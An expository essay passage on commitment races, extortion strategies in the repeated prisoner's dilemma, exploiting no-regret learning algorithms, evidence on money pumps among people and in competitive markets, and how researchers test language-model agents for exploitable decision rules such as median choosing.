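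For example, suppose Ada and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben can't receive more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of their maximum, which is $66.67 for Ada and $33.33 for Ben. If Ada has bound herself to reject anything below $66.67 and Ben has bound himself to reject anything below $50, no division will satisfy both, and each will see the other as the bully.

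Kokotajlo argues that even if intelligent agents foresee this, they may commit while they still know too little to do it well. They would all benefit from waiting and learning more, but each benefits individually from committing before the others do.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out costly threats, so there is little reason to expect AI systems to. Kokotajlo answers that a program can commit by changing its code, which also makes the commitment easier to believe. It may also have less to lose from retaliation and less concern for its reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how often such races would happen, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is big.

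### Policies that depend on the other side's policy

One remedy is to make the commitment conditional. In the repeated sale, the buyer could pay $60 to sellers who have committed to that price and at most $50 to everyone else. This does better than either fixed limit if the sellers don't change their behaviour. But it gives every adaptive seller a reason to commit to $60, and if the buyer accepts any price a seller commits to, sellers will commit to $99.99.

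The buyer could instead give in only to sellers who would have committed to $60 whatever the buyer's policy was. A seller who commits in order to exploit the buyer then gets nothing, so has no incentive to do it. But it is hard to tell the two kinds of seller apart, because a seller who is trying to exploit the buyer will try to hide it.

The two sides could also inspect each other's policies. A buyer might offer an even split, at $60, to any seller whose policy also accepts an even split. For this to work, each side must be able to verify that the other will follow the policy it shows, and the policies must not wait forever for each other's answers. Both sides must also agree on what counts as an even split, and Ada and Ben did not.

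*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, suggested that an agent can resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days, but still thinks the proposal might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

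Refusing at random can limit the damage. Suppose the buyer considers $50 fair and buys at $60 with a probability of only 74%. A seller who charges $60 then makes an average of 0.74 × $40 = $29.60, slightly less than the $30 he would make by charging $50, so he gains nothing by committing to the higher price. If he has already committed, the buyer still gains an average of $29.60 from dealing with him, whereas always refusing would gain the buyer nothing. On average, the buyer now does better with this policy than with a fixed $60 limit until about 49% of sellers have committed to $60, compared with 20% if he always refused that price.

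The higher the price, the less often the buyer accepts. A seller who asks for $90 would make $70 on a sale, so the buyer accepts that price only 42% of the time.

Under this policy, the buyer must sometimes turn down an item that would have gained it $40. An agent that reconsiders at that point will buy, and sellers who expect this will ignore the threat of refusal. The 74% rule does not deter a seller who maximises the median profit from each sale. At $60 he is more likely than not to make the sale, so his median profit is $40, compared with $30 at the lower price. To deter him, the buyer would have to refuse at least half the time.

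### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated sale, a fixed policy hurt the buyer when it revealed how much sellers could charge, but helped when it forced them to charge less. A result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how strong a fixed policy can be against an opponent that adapts. In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

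Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. One of these strategies guarantees that the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the victim's. The extortioner looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

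| Last round | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the victim's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the change from the extortioner's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) to its chance of cooperating next. In every row, this change is 1/26 of the number in the second column. Over a long series, the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The second column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the victim.

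If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the victim 1.91, whereas both get 1 if the victim always defects. A victim that cares only about its own score therefore does best by cooperating every time. Press and Dyson simulated victims that adjusted their strategies in small steps to raise their scores, against an extortioner demanding five times the victim's gain. All of them ended up cooperating fully, which gave the victim 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94.

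The result assumes that the game goes on indefinitely and that players care about their long-run average payoff, without giving earlier rounds extra weight. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the victim. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits Akin with proving that zero-determinant strategies control payoffs even against opponents that don't base their moves on the last round alone. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) notes that most of this work covers games with two actions and linear relations between payoffs, so it is less clear how much control a player can have in other settings.

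A victim that realises it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. The victim then loses up to 0.91 per round and the extortioner up to 2.73, so an extortioner that notices the refusal may give in. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", so each side again wants to be the one that can't adapt.

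The victim can also commit first. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner gets its highest score by offering a fair split. When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so each averages 1. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, extortionate strategies don't take over evolving populations.

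### Selling to a buyer that learns

An agent that learns from experience also follows a policy, since its learning rule determines how it responds to any series of offers. Many such rules have a guarantee called no regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is the difference between what it would have earned from the best single action, repeated throughout, and what it did earn:

Regret = max over i of Σ r_i,t − Σ r_chosen,t, summing over rounds 1 to T,

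where r_i,t is the reward for action i in round t. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. This sounds like good protection, but Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed that a seller can exploit many standard versions.

In their example, with the amounts changed to dollars, a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. Each item is worth $25 to the buyer with probability one half, $50 with probability one quarter and $100 with probability one quarter. If the seller sets one price for all the rounds, it can make at most $25 per round, or $30,000 in total.

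The seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $100 for the rest. The buyer learns separately for each value, and picks whichever option has earned the most so far, either taking the item or staying out:

- When the item is worth $100, the buyer never loses by taking it, so it takes it throughout.
- When it is worth $50, the buyer gains $50 per item in the first half and loses $50 per item in the second. Its total reaches zero only at the end, so it also takes the item throughout.
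- When it is worth $25, the buyer gains $25 per item and then loses $75 per item. Its total reaches zero after round 800, and it stops.

The seller therefore sells every item from round 601 to round 800 for $20,000, and about half of the remaining 400 for another $20,000, which makes $40,000 in total. With a more complicated scheme, the seller can collect almost the full value of the items, $60,000.

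The buyer's no-regret guarantee still holds. Staying out is one of its options and earns nothing, so the guarantee means the buyer cannot do much worse than if it had never traded. In this example it keeps about $15,000, so the scheme leaves it with a bad bargain but not a sure loss.

The scheme assumes that the buyer is "mean-based", meaning it almost always picks the action with the best total so far. Several popular algorithms do this, including EXP3 and Multiplicative Weights. The seller must also know the number of rounds, and the buyer must be willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never overbids, the seller in the example can still make about $35,000 by lowering a minimum price over time.

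Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule that blocks the scheme. The buyer compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less to it. For example, when the item is worth $50, the comparison shows that the buyer would have earned more by stopping at round 800, as it did when the item was worth $25. Against this rule, the seller can't earn more in the long run than it would by setting the best fixed price.

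### What better learning can and can't prevent

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis from sales to games in general. It shows that, under mild conditions, the counterparty can get at least about its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. This value is the most the counterparty could get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond as well as it can.

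Against a mean-based learner, it can sometimes get more. In their example, the counterparty chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the counterparty's payoff, then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterparty's Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner first settles on Left. After the counterparty switches, Left's total soon falls below Right's, which is zero. Middle is now the best action, but it lost 500 in the first half, and its total reaches Right's only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half, and the counterparty makes about 1,000.

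A learner can prevent this by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret is the total the learner would have gained if, for each action, it had played the best alternative in every round where it chose that action. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner about 500 more. Deng and colleagues proved that a counterparty can't beat its Stackelberg value by any lasting amount per round against a learner with low swap regret. The same is true if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

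Low swap regret doesn't protect the learner from a counterparty that commits first. If a seller in the repeated sale always charges $99.99, a buyer with low swap regret will learn to buy, because a one-cent gain is better than nothing. The seller gets $79.99 of the $80 surplus, which is its Stackelberg value. To get a better share, the buyer would have to refuse offers that benefit it, but minimising regret trains it to accept them.

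Recent work has made these protections easier to obtain and extended them to new settings. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) shows how to convert any no-regret bidding algorithm into one that limits the auctioneer's revenue to the most it could earn by repeating a single auction every round. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) provides similar conversions for first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid.

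Budgets make the problem harder, because a learner that spends now may be unable to take a better opportunity later. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an algorithm that still prevents manipulation by limiting the counterparty to what it could earn by committing to at most two phases of play, plus an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm also learns to respond well when the opponent's play stays the same for long stretches.

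Their algorithm has to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A counterparty that can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round, but it would win only half on average against a learner that flips a fair coin. A median chooser that judges each round separately has no reason to randomise, because a 50% chance of a point has a median of zero, the same as certain defeat. If it ranks policies for 100 rounds by their median total, it will randomise, because randomising raises the median from 0 to 50 points.

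A counterparty can exploit a learner whose observations are noisy, even though the noise might make the learner harder to predict. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a penalty kick in football. A kicker can exploit a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that has worked in the past, even if the goalkeeper's records contain errors. For a common class of algorithms, the kicker's extra gain can still grow with the square root of the number of kicks, so a hundred times as many kicks makes it ten times larger, while the gain per kick shrinks towards zero. The kicker must know the goalkeeper's learning rule and, for one of the paper's two methods, must also have a good estimate of the goalkeeper's average long-run response.

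*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that finding the most profitable way to exploit a learner is NP-hard in general, even for a counterparty that knows the learner's payoffs, so there is probably no fast method that works in every game. But a counterparty can make money without finding the best scheme, and the scheme with 600 free items is very simple.

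Someone deciding whether to use a learning algorithm can test it for this weakness without reading its code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a statistical test that estimates a pricing algorithm's swap regret from market data. With enough rounds, the test will very probably pass algorithms whose swap regret is below a chosen level and fail those with more than twice that level. It is less reliable if the tester doesn't know the seller's costs, because prices that are too high can look sensible for a seller with higher costs.

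## Whether exploitation happens among people and in markets

Researchers have found hardly any cases of people paying again and again for what they already had, even though many people make the Allais choices and break the axioms in other ways, which should make them easy targets for a money pump. Perhaps people notice and stop, or the sums are too small to bother with. A counterparty may also need to know too much about the victim, or rival traders may compete the profit away. There is some evidence for each explanation, but most of it concerns violations other than the median chooser's.

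### Attempts to pump people

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded one attempt at exploitation. A student compared two bets for points. Bet A had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. He chose B over A three times but priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Psychologists call this mismatch a preference reversal.

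In an interview afterwards, Lichtenstein sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and bought B back for 401, which left him 149 points down. Before the cycle was over, he noticed that he was losing, and he then asked how many times they were going to do this. But he never found a set of answers he was happy with. Pricing A at 399 would have removed the inconsistency, but he thought A was worth more than that, and he still preferred to play B.

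Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that such inconsistencies leave people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, none of which showed a person being exploited continually through cyclic choices. Of another 1,036 articles, mostly on preference reversals, only four measured what the reversals cost. In all four, the experimenters traded against inconsistent participants, much as Lichtenstein did.

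Most participants soon changed their answers. Chu and Chu counted 39 reversals before the trading began and 5 after at most two trades. In a group without the two-trade limit, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after nine. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds. The exception was an experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, where reversals stayed as common as before but cost 39% less on average.

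Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful inconsistency. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They stress that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there is none, since researchers may have taken the harm for granted or failed to publish studies that found nothing.

The review also leaves out violations of the independence axiom, the kind that matters most for median choosers. Arkes and colleagues searched for violations of "independence", but they meant the rule that adding a third option to a menu shouldn't reverse a preference between the first two, whereas the axiom is about mixing gambles. Lichtenstein's trades would not have worked on a median chooser. Bet B has a median of 400 points and bet A a median of minus 150, so a median chooser would both choose B and put a higher price on it.

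### Learning from a loss

The experiments made the losses easy to see. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that Chu and Chu compelled inconsistent participants to make the losing trades. Loomes and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory meet such open money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. People probably resist these tricks through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

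Loomes and colleagues then ran repeated auctions in which nobody exploited the participants' inconsistencies. The gap between what people would pay for an item and what they would accept to part with it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decrease. A wrong valuation in an auction hurts a bidder only if it leads to a bad purchase or a missed bargain. Someone who bids $15 for an item worth $10 to them loses nothing if the price turns out to be $20, and so has no reason to reconsider.

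An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether found that reversals became less common over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect this was partly because participants were just moving their bids towards the prices they had seen.

Some preference reversals may be mistakes. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing data in *Preference Reversals*. In experiments that gave participants a financial reason to state their true values, a model of stable preferences with random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. A counterparty can plan a series of trades around a preference but can't count on someone making the same mistake twice.

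### What a household's shopping would yield

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how much money someone could in principle extract from ordinary shoppers. Suppose a household buys basket x₁ at prices p₁ in one month and basket x₂ at prices p₂ in another. If each basket cost at least as much as the other would have at the time, and at least one cost strictly more, no stable ranking of baskets explains both purchases. The money pump index is then

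MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p.

For example, suppose a packet of coffee costs $6 and a packet of tea $4 in the first month, and the household buys three packets of coffee and two of tea for $26. In the second month the prices swap, and it buys two packets of coffee and three of tea, again for $26. In each month the other basket would have cost $24. A trader who bought each basket in the month when it cost $24 and sold it to the household in the month when it cost $26 would make $4 in total. The index is this $4 divided by the $52 the household spent, or about 8%.

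Echenique and colleagues applied this to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in an American city over 104 weeks, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated the axioms at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household with average food spending of $213. Poorer and smaller households had larger violations.

Even these sums may overstate the inconsistency, because the records gave shelf prices and some shoppers had used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors of that size could explain the violations and couldn't rule out that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient by design, but about 5% of the violations stood out only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

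The 6% is also per violation, and violations were rare. The median household in the study had two inconsistent pairs of months out of a possible 325. At about $25 a pair, a perfect exploiter would have made about $50 from that household in two years, before the cost of storing the groceries. That is too little to attract a real exploiter, and Echenique and colleagues describe theirs as fictional.

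The index misses some departures from expected utility maximisation. When the researchers simulated households that split their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axioms. A median chooser would score zero, because it ranks baskets consistently when no risk is involved. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) develops the theory behind such measures, but the index can't detect the weak pumps that exploit violations of independence.

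### What a counterparty has to know

Finding an inconsistency can take a lot of work. With 26 periods of shopping there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those of up to four periods. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the average index over all cycles is impractical for large datasets. A counterparty has an easier task because it needs to find only one profitable cycle.

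It is harder to know what the victim cares about. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. His choices look inconsistent to anyone who considers only the fruit and not his manners. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay critical of Gustafsson, similarly argues that someone who repeatedly pays to travel from one city to another and back gets what they pay for if they value the journeys.

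The same doubt applies to most everyday examples. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, began after its poster had spent months looking for a clear case without finding one. Readers suggested casinos, but others replied that gamblers may be paying for excitement. Another suggestion was that some people take out a high-interest loan against their salary every month for years, when a few months of thrift would free them from it. That may show only that they value money now much more than money later. Perhaps the closest case was one reader's acquaintance, who kept buying games consoles, finding he couldn't pay the rent, and selling them cheaply to friends. This is a second-hand anecdote, and nobody seems to have set out to exploit him.

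Another reader observed that a successful money pump eventually stops working, because its victims either run out of money or realise they are being exploited. In penny auctions, where bidders pay for every bid whether or not they win, customers do seem to drift away as they realise what is happening.

### Do people choose by quantile?

A counterparty that wanted to exploit quantile maximisers would first need to find them. In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) tested how common such people are. Participants chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers fitted a quantile model and an expected-utility model to each person's choices. Participants then picked a decision rule directly from a menu.

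The quantile model did better than expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure of fit. De Castro and colleagues also found that most people were risk-averse under either model. In a separate experiment on investment portfolios, De Castro, Galvao and Kim found that quantiles predicted choices better than a model based on the mean and the spread when people could easily see how the payoffs differed, but worse when the comparison was difficult.

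So at least a sizeable minority of people choose more like quantile maximisers than like expected-utility maximisers. This doesn't mean they can be exploited in practice, because a good fit to single choices doesn't show what someone would do if a counterparty offered to swap their tickets back after a failed draw. They might keep to their plan or recognise the trick.

### How rival traders protect a consumer

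Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The theorem allows consumers to hold any beliefs, however mistaken, about their own future behaviour. It assumes that their preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on other days.

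Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a consumer who has three units of goods for day one, two for day two and one for day three. Her utility from each day is the logarithm of what she consumes. On day one, she gives that day full weight and each later day half, so she cares equally about days two and three. When day two comes, she will give it full weight and day three only half, but she doesn't foresee this change.

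| Units on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can exploit this change in her preferences. He first offers to even out her goods across days two and three, keeping some for himself but leaving her just willing to accept. On day two she would rather have more right away, so he shifts goods back from day three and again keeps some. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start.

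A rival who took a smaller cut would win her business and still make a profit, so competition continues until traders exchange one unit on any day for one unit on any other. At those rates she can move her six units between days but can't lose any, so she can't end with less on one day without having more on another. When she changes her mind, she therefore returns to the allocation she started with.

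Fees weaken this protection. If each trade carried a small fee, she would end up where she started minus two fees, a sure loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. A consumer with foresight would anticipate the round trip and decline the first trade.

The theorem doesn't cover median choosers, who judge each possible outcome by its place among the others. But a similar argument shows that they are protected if competing dealers know the odds and care about average profit. Before the $10 draw, ticket A is worth 60 cents on average and ticket B is worth $2.40. A lone dealer could charge the agent almost $9 to swap A for B, but competition would push the price down to $1.80. After a failed draw, B is worth $4 and A is worth $1, so dealers would pay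 the agent $3 to swap B back for A.

The agent then has $8.20 if the draw succeeds and $2.20 if it fails, compared with $10 and $1 if it had kept A. Its average payoff is $4.60 whether or not it trades. Trades at average value never change the agent's average payoff, and a sure loss would lower it, so no series of such trades can produce a sure loss.

### Where competition doesn't help

Laibson's slides contrast two mistakes about apples. If you think eating an apple will save your life, you would pay $10 million for one, but a shop charges you the same as everyone else. If you think only one farm's apples will save you, and the farmer knows it, he can charge you $10 million.

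The theorem assumes that traders take the market price as given, but an agent that deals with only one counterparty faces a price set for it in particular. The agent can't compare offers or reverse a bad trade with somebody else. The counterparty also decides which trades will be available later, so it can charge $3 for a promise not to offer one. Tickets designed for a single buyer create the same problem even in a busy market, because nobody else sells them.

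Even full competition rules out only sure losses. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. She again trades to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse by her preferences on each of the three days. The theorem also depends on its assumption about time. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition and notes that for some changing preferences a competitive equilibrium may not exist at all.

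Hidden charges can survive competition too. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers pay $90 a year in fees that they didn't expect. Competition pushes the price of the account down to $55. Careless customers then pay a total of $145, while careful ones pay $55 and avoid the fees with effort worth perhaps $10. A rival with no hidden fees would have to charge everyone $100. If it taught careless customers about the fees, they would stay with their current bank and avoid them, so the rival has no reason to teach them. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

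### Does it matter that real pumps are rare?

According to Laibson, economists have used money pumps to argue that unusual preferences can't matter much. One version of the argument is that people with such preferences would go bankrupt. Another is that few people can have them, since we don't see people being pumped. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undercuts both, because competition can protect people however unusual their preferences are.

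Gustafsson makes neither argument. He uses money pumps to test whether preferences are rational, so the pumps only have to be possible. What the agent loses in a pump can be money or anything else it would rather keep. In most real swindles, as with the bank's unexpected fees, the exploiter knows more than the agent, which Gustafsson rules out. Textbook pumps could therefore be very rare while exploitation in the everyday sense is common.

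His reply succeeds against anyone who infers from the rarity of money pumps that the preferences are rational. Arkes and colleagues disagree with him more fundamentally, because they judge a way of choosing by how well it serves people in their actual environment. They cite an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson in which people who violated expected utility and consistency over time earned more on average. By that standard, it matters a great deal whether anyone actually makes the offers, and it matters just as much for estimating how much an agent will lose.

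### From people to machines

Lichtenstein's student protected himself by noticing that he was losing points. A program that ranks gambles by their median and considers only what can still happen ignores such losses and pays the tenth fee as readily as the first. A designer could forbid the program from buying back what it has just sold, but a counterparty could then try a slightly different gamble or trade under another name.

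Small stakes protect shoppers from exploitation, but they may not protect a machine. A program that loses a cent on each of 1,000 trades a day loses $3,650 a year, and its counterparty can automate its own side of the trades. A counterparty with a copy of the program can also test offers privately until one works, then make that offer to every other copy. People are harder to study this way, partly because they change their answers after being exploited.

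We therefore can't infer from the human experiments how often such a machine would lose money. The experiments mostly tested for preference cycles and mismatched prices, which a median chooser doesn't have, and their subjects could learn from the results. Language models are trained on human writing but may not be as cautious as people, so researchers have to test them directly.

The argument about competition applies better to AI agents, because it depends on prices rather than the trader's psychology. A machine that never tires or grows suspicious still can't suffer a sure loss if it trades only at prices that match the odds. But its designer has to make sure it can reach several independent dealers and asks them all for a price, because a median chooser left to itself would accept the first offer that raised its median.

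## Testing language-model agents for exploitability

A tester can look for a median-like rule in a language model without knowing how the model works inside. The tester can ask it paired questions about gambles, or announce a series of trades in advance, carry them out and count the money the model loses. A second program can also search for trades on which the model loses. Researchers have mostly asked questions and have rarely traded. They have found many inconsistencies, but no published test has extracted money from a model by exploiting a median or any other quantile rule.

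### Asking about gambles

To test the independence axiom, the tester asks a model to choose between two gambles, then adds the same risk to both and asks again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer. For example, an agent that picks the option with the higher median payoff would choose a 60% chance of $100 over a sure $50, but would switch to the $50 option if both carried an extra 20% risk of paying nothing.

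*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. For the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

The researchers then added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility each model assigned to a lottery, as implied by its choices, with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller for more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the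 largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The lottery results are evidence against a median rule in the larger models, because a median chooser would value a 50% chance of $100 at $0. The low rate of cycles doesn't help rule out a median rule, because a median chooser would have no cycles either.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) broke economic rationality down into many separate elements and scored 14 models on them. The resulting report card for each model is useful for finding weak spots, but it doesn't show whether a single decision rule produced the scores.

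Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms of expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, and they tended to maximise expected money even without instructions to do so. But a median chooser, which ranks gambles by their median payoff, would pass the paper's sample questions for independence and continuity. The independence question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise. The medians are $30 and $20, so a median chooser prefers the first option, just as it would prefer a certain $30 to a certain $20.

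In the continuity question, models choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising in steps. A median chooser and a mean maximiser both switch to the gamble at about 50%. Replacing the $20 with $12 would distinguish them, because the mean maximiser would then switch at 10% and the median chooser would still switch at about 50%. The prompts also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the test partly measured whether the models follow instructions.

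In another of their experiments, the models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it. A median chooser would take every gamble with a chance of winning above 50% and refuse the others, so it would gamble half the time whatever the average payoff. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply to the gamble once the average payoff exceeded the sure amount, so it was not choosing by the median.

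Those results came from models with reasoning turned on. Models that didn't reason often barely responded to the gamble's average payoff. Random answers would produce this flat pattern, but so would choosing by the median payoff. Sorting the same answers by the chance of winning would distinguish the two, since only a median chooser would never gamble below 50% and always gamble above it.

Transitivity tests can miss agents that choose the gamble with the highest median payoff. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices between simple gambles from ten Llama models, using six wordings. They found only 11 clear violations of transitivity, all in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. But no gamble had more than a 50% chance of winning, so they all had a median payoff of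 $0, and an agent that chose by median would have been indifferent between them all.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models. All twelve were averse to risk. If the returns follow a bell curve, the median equals the mean, so an agent that maximised the median would have ignored the standard deviation. But an agent that maximised a lower quantile, such as the 30% quantile, would have avoided risk as the models did, so these results don't rule out that the models maximise a lower quantile.

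The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920. This condition concerns adding a third option to a menu and is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing gambles.

Researchers can also fit several decision rules to a model's choices and see which fits best. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares five, including expected value, expected utility and two versions of prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently. None of the five is a quantile rule, so the comparison can't show whether one would fit better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that prospect theory fits GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 1.00) but GPT-4.1's much less well (0.53). Prospect theory therefore leaves little for a median rule to explain in GPT-5.1's choices. It leaves more unexplained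 in GPT-4.1's, which could reflect a median rule or noise.

A single answer rarely shows which decision rule a model follows. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St Petersburg game to test whether models that bid like people also evaluate risk coherently when the game changes. A modest bid could come from a median rule, a cautious utility function or imitation of human answers. Varying a limit on the number of flips would help distinguish these explanations. Cutting the limit from 40 flips to 10 lowers the average payout from $40 to $10 but leaves the median at $2.

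### Noise that looks like a rule

Language models usually answer partly at random, so two answers can conflict by accident. Random errors can even look like a systematic violation of expected utility theory. Suppose a model maximises expected utility except for random mistakes, and picks the safer of two gambles 80% of the time. If the tester divides both chances of winning by four, the difference in expected utility shrinks, so the model makes more mistakes and might pick the safer gamble only 60% of the time.

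Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time in the first question of an Allais pair and 60% of the time in the second, with each choice independent. It will choose the safer gamble and then the riskier one in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs, but make the opposite switch in only 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. This looks like the usual Allais pattern, although the model's underlying preference never changed. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that random choices can bias the standard test against expected utility in this way. A tester can reduce the problem by repeating each question many times and counting a violation only if the majority choice changes. In this example, the majority choice is the safer gamble in both questions, so the tester would not count a violation.

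An agent can also lose money by choosing at random. A program that accepts each swap with probability one half, and pays a one-cent fee when it accepts, loses half a cent per offer on average. It has no stable preferences for a counterparty to exploit, but a test that only measures losses would classify it as exploitable.

Some inconsistency in language models' choices is more structured than random error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They found that a single ranking with independent random errors couldn't explain the answers, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than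 an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test is stricter than a test for cycles. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time fails if it picks A over C only 60% of the time, even though its majority preferences contain no cycle. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than one noisy ranking. Such a model would be hard to money-pump, because it might accept a swap in one conversation and refuse it in the next.

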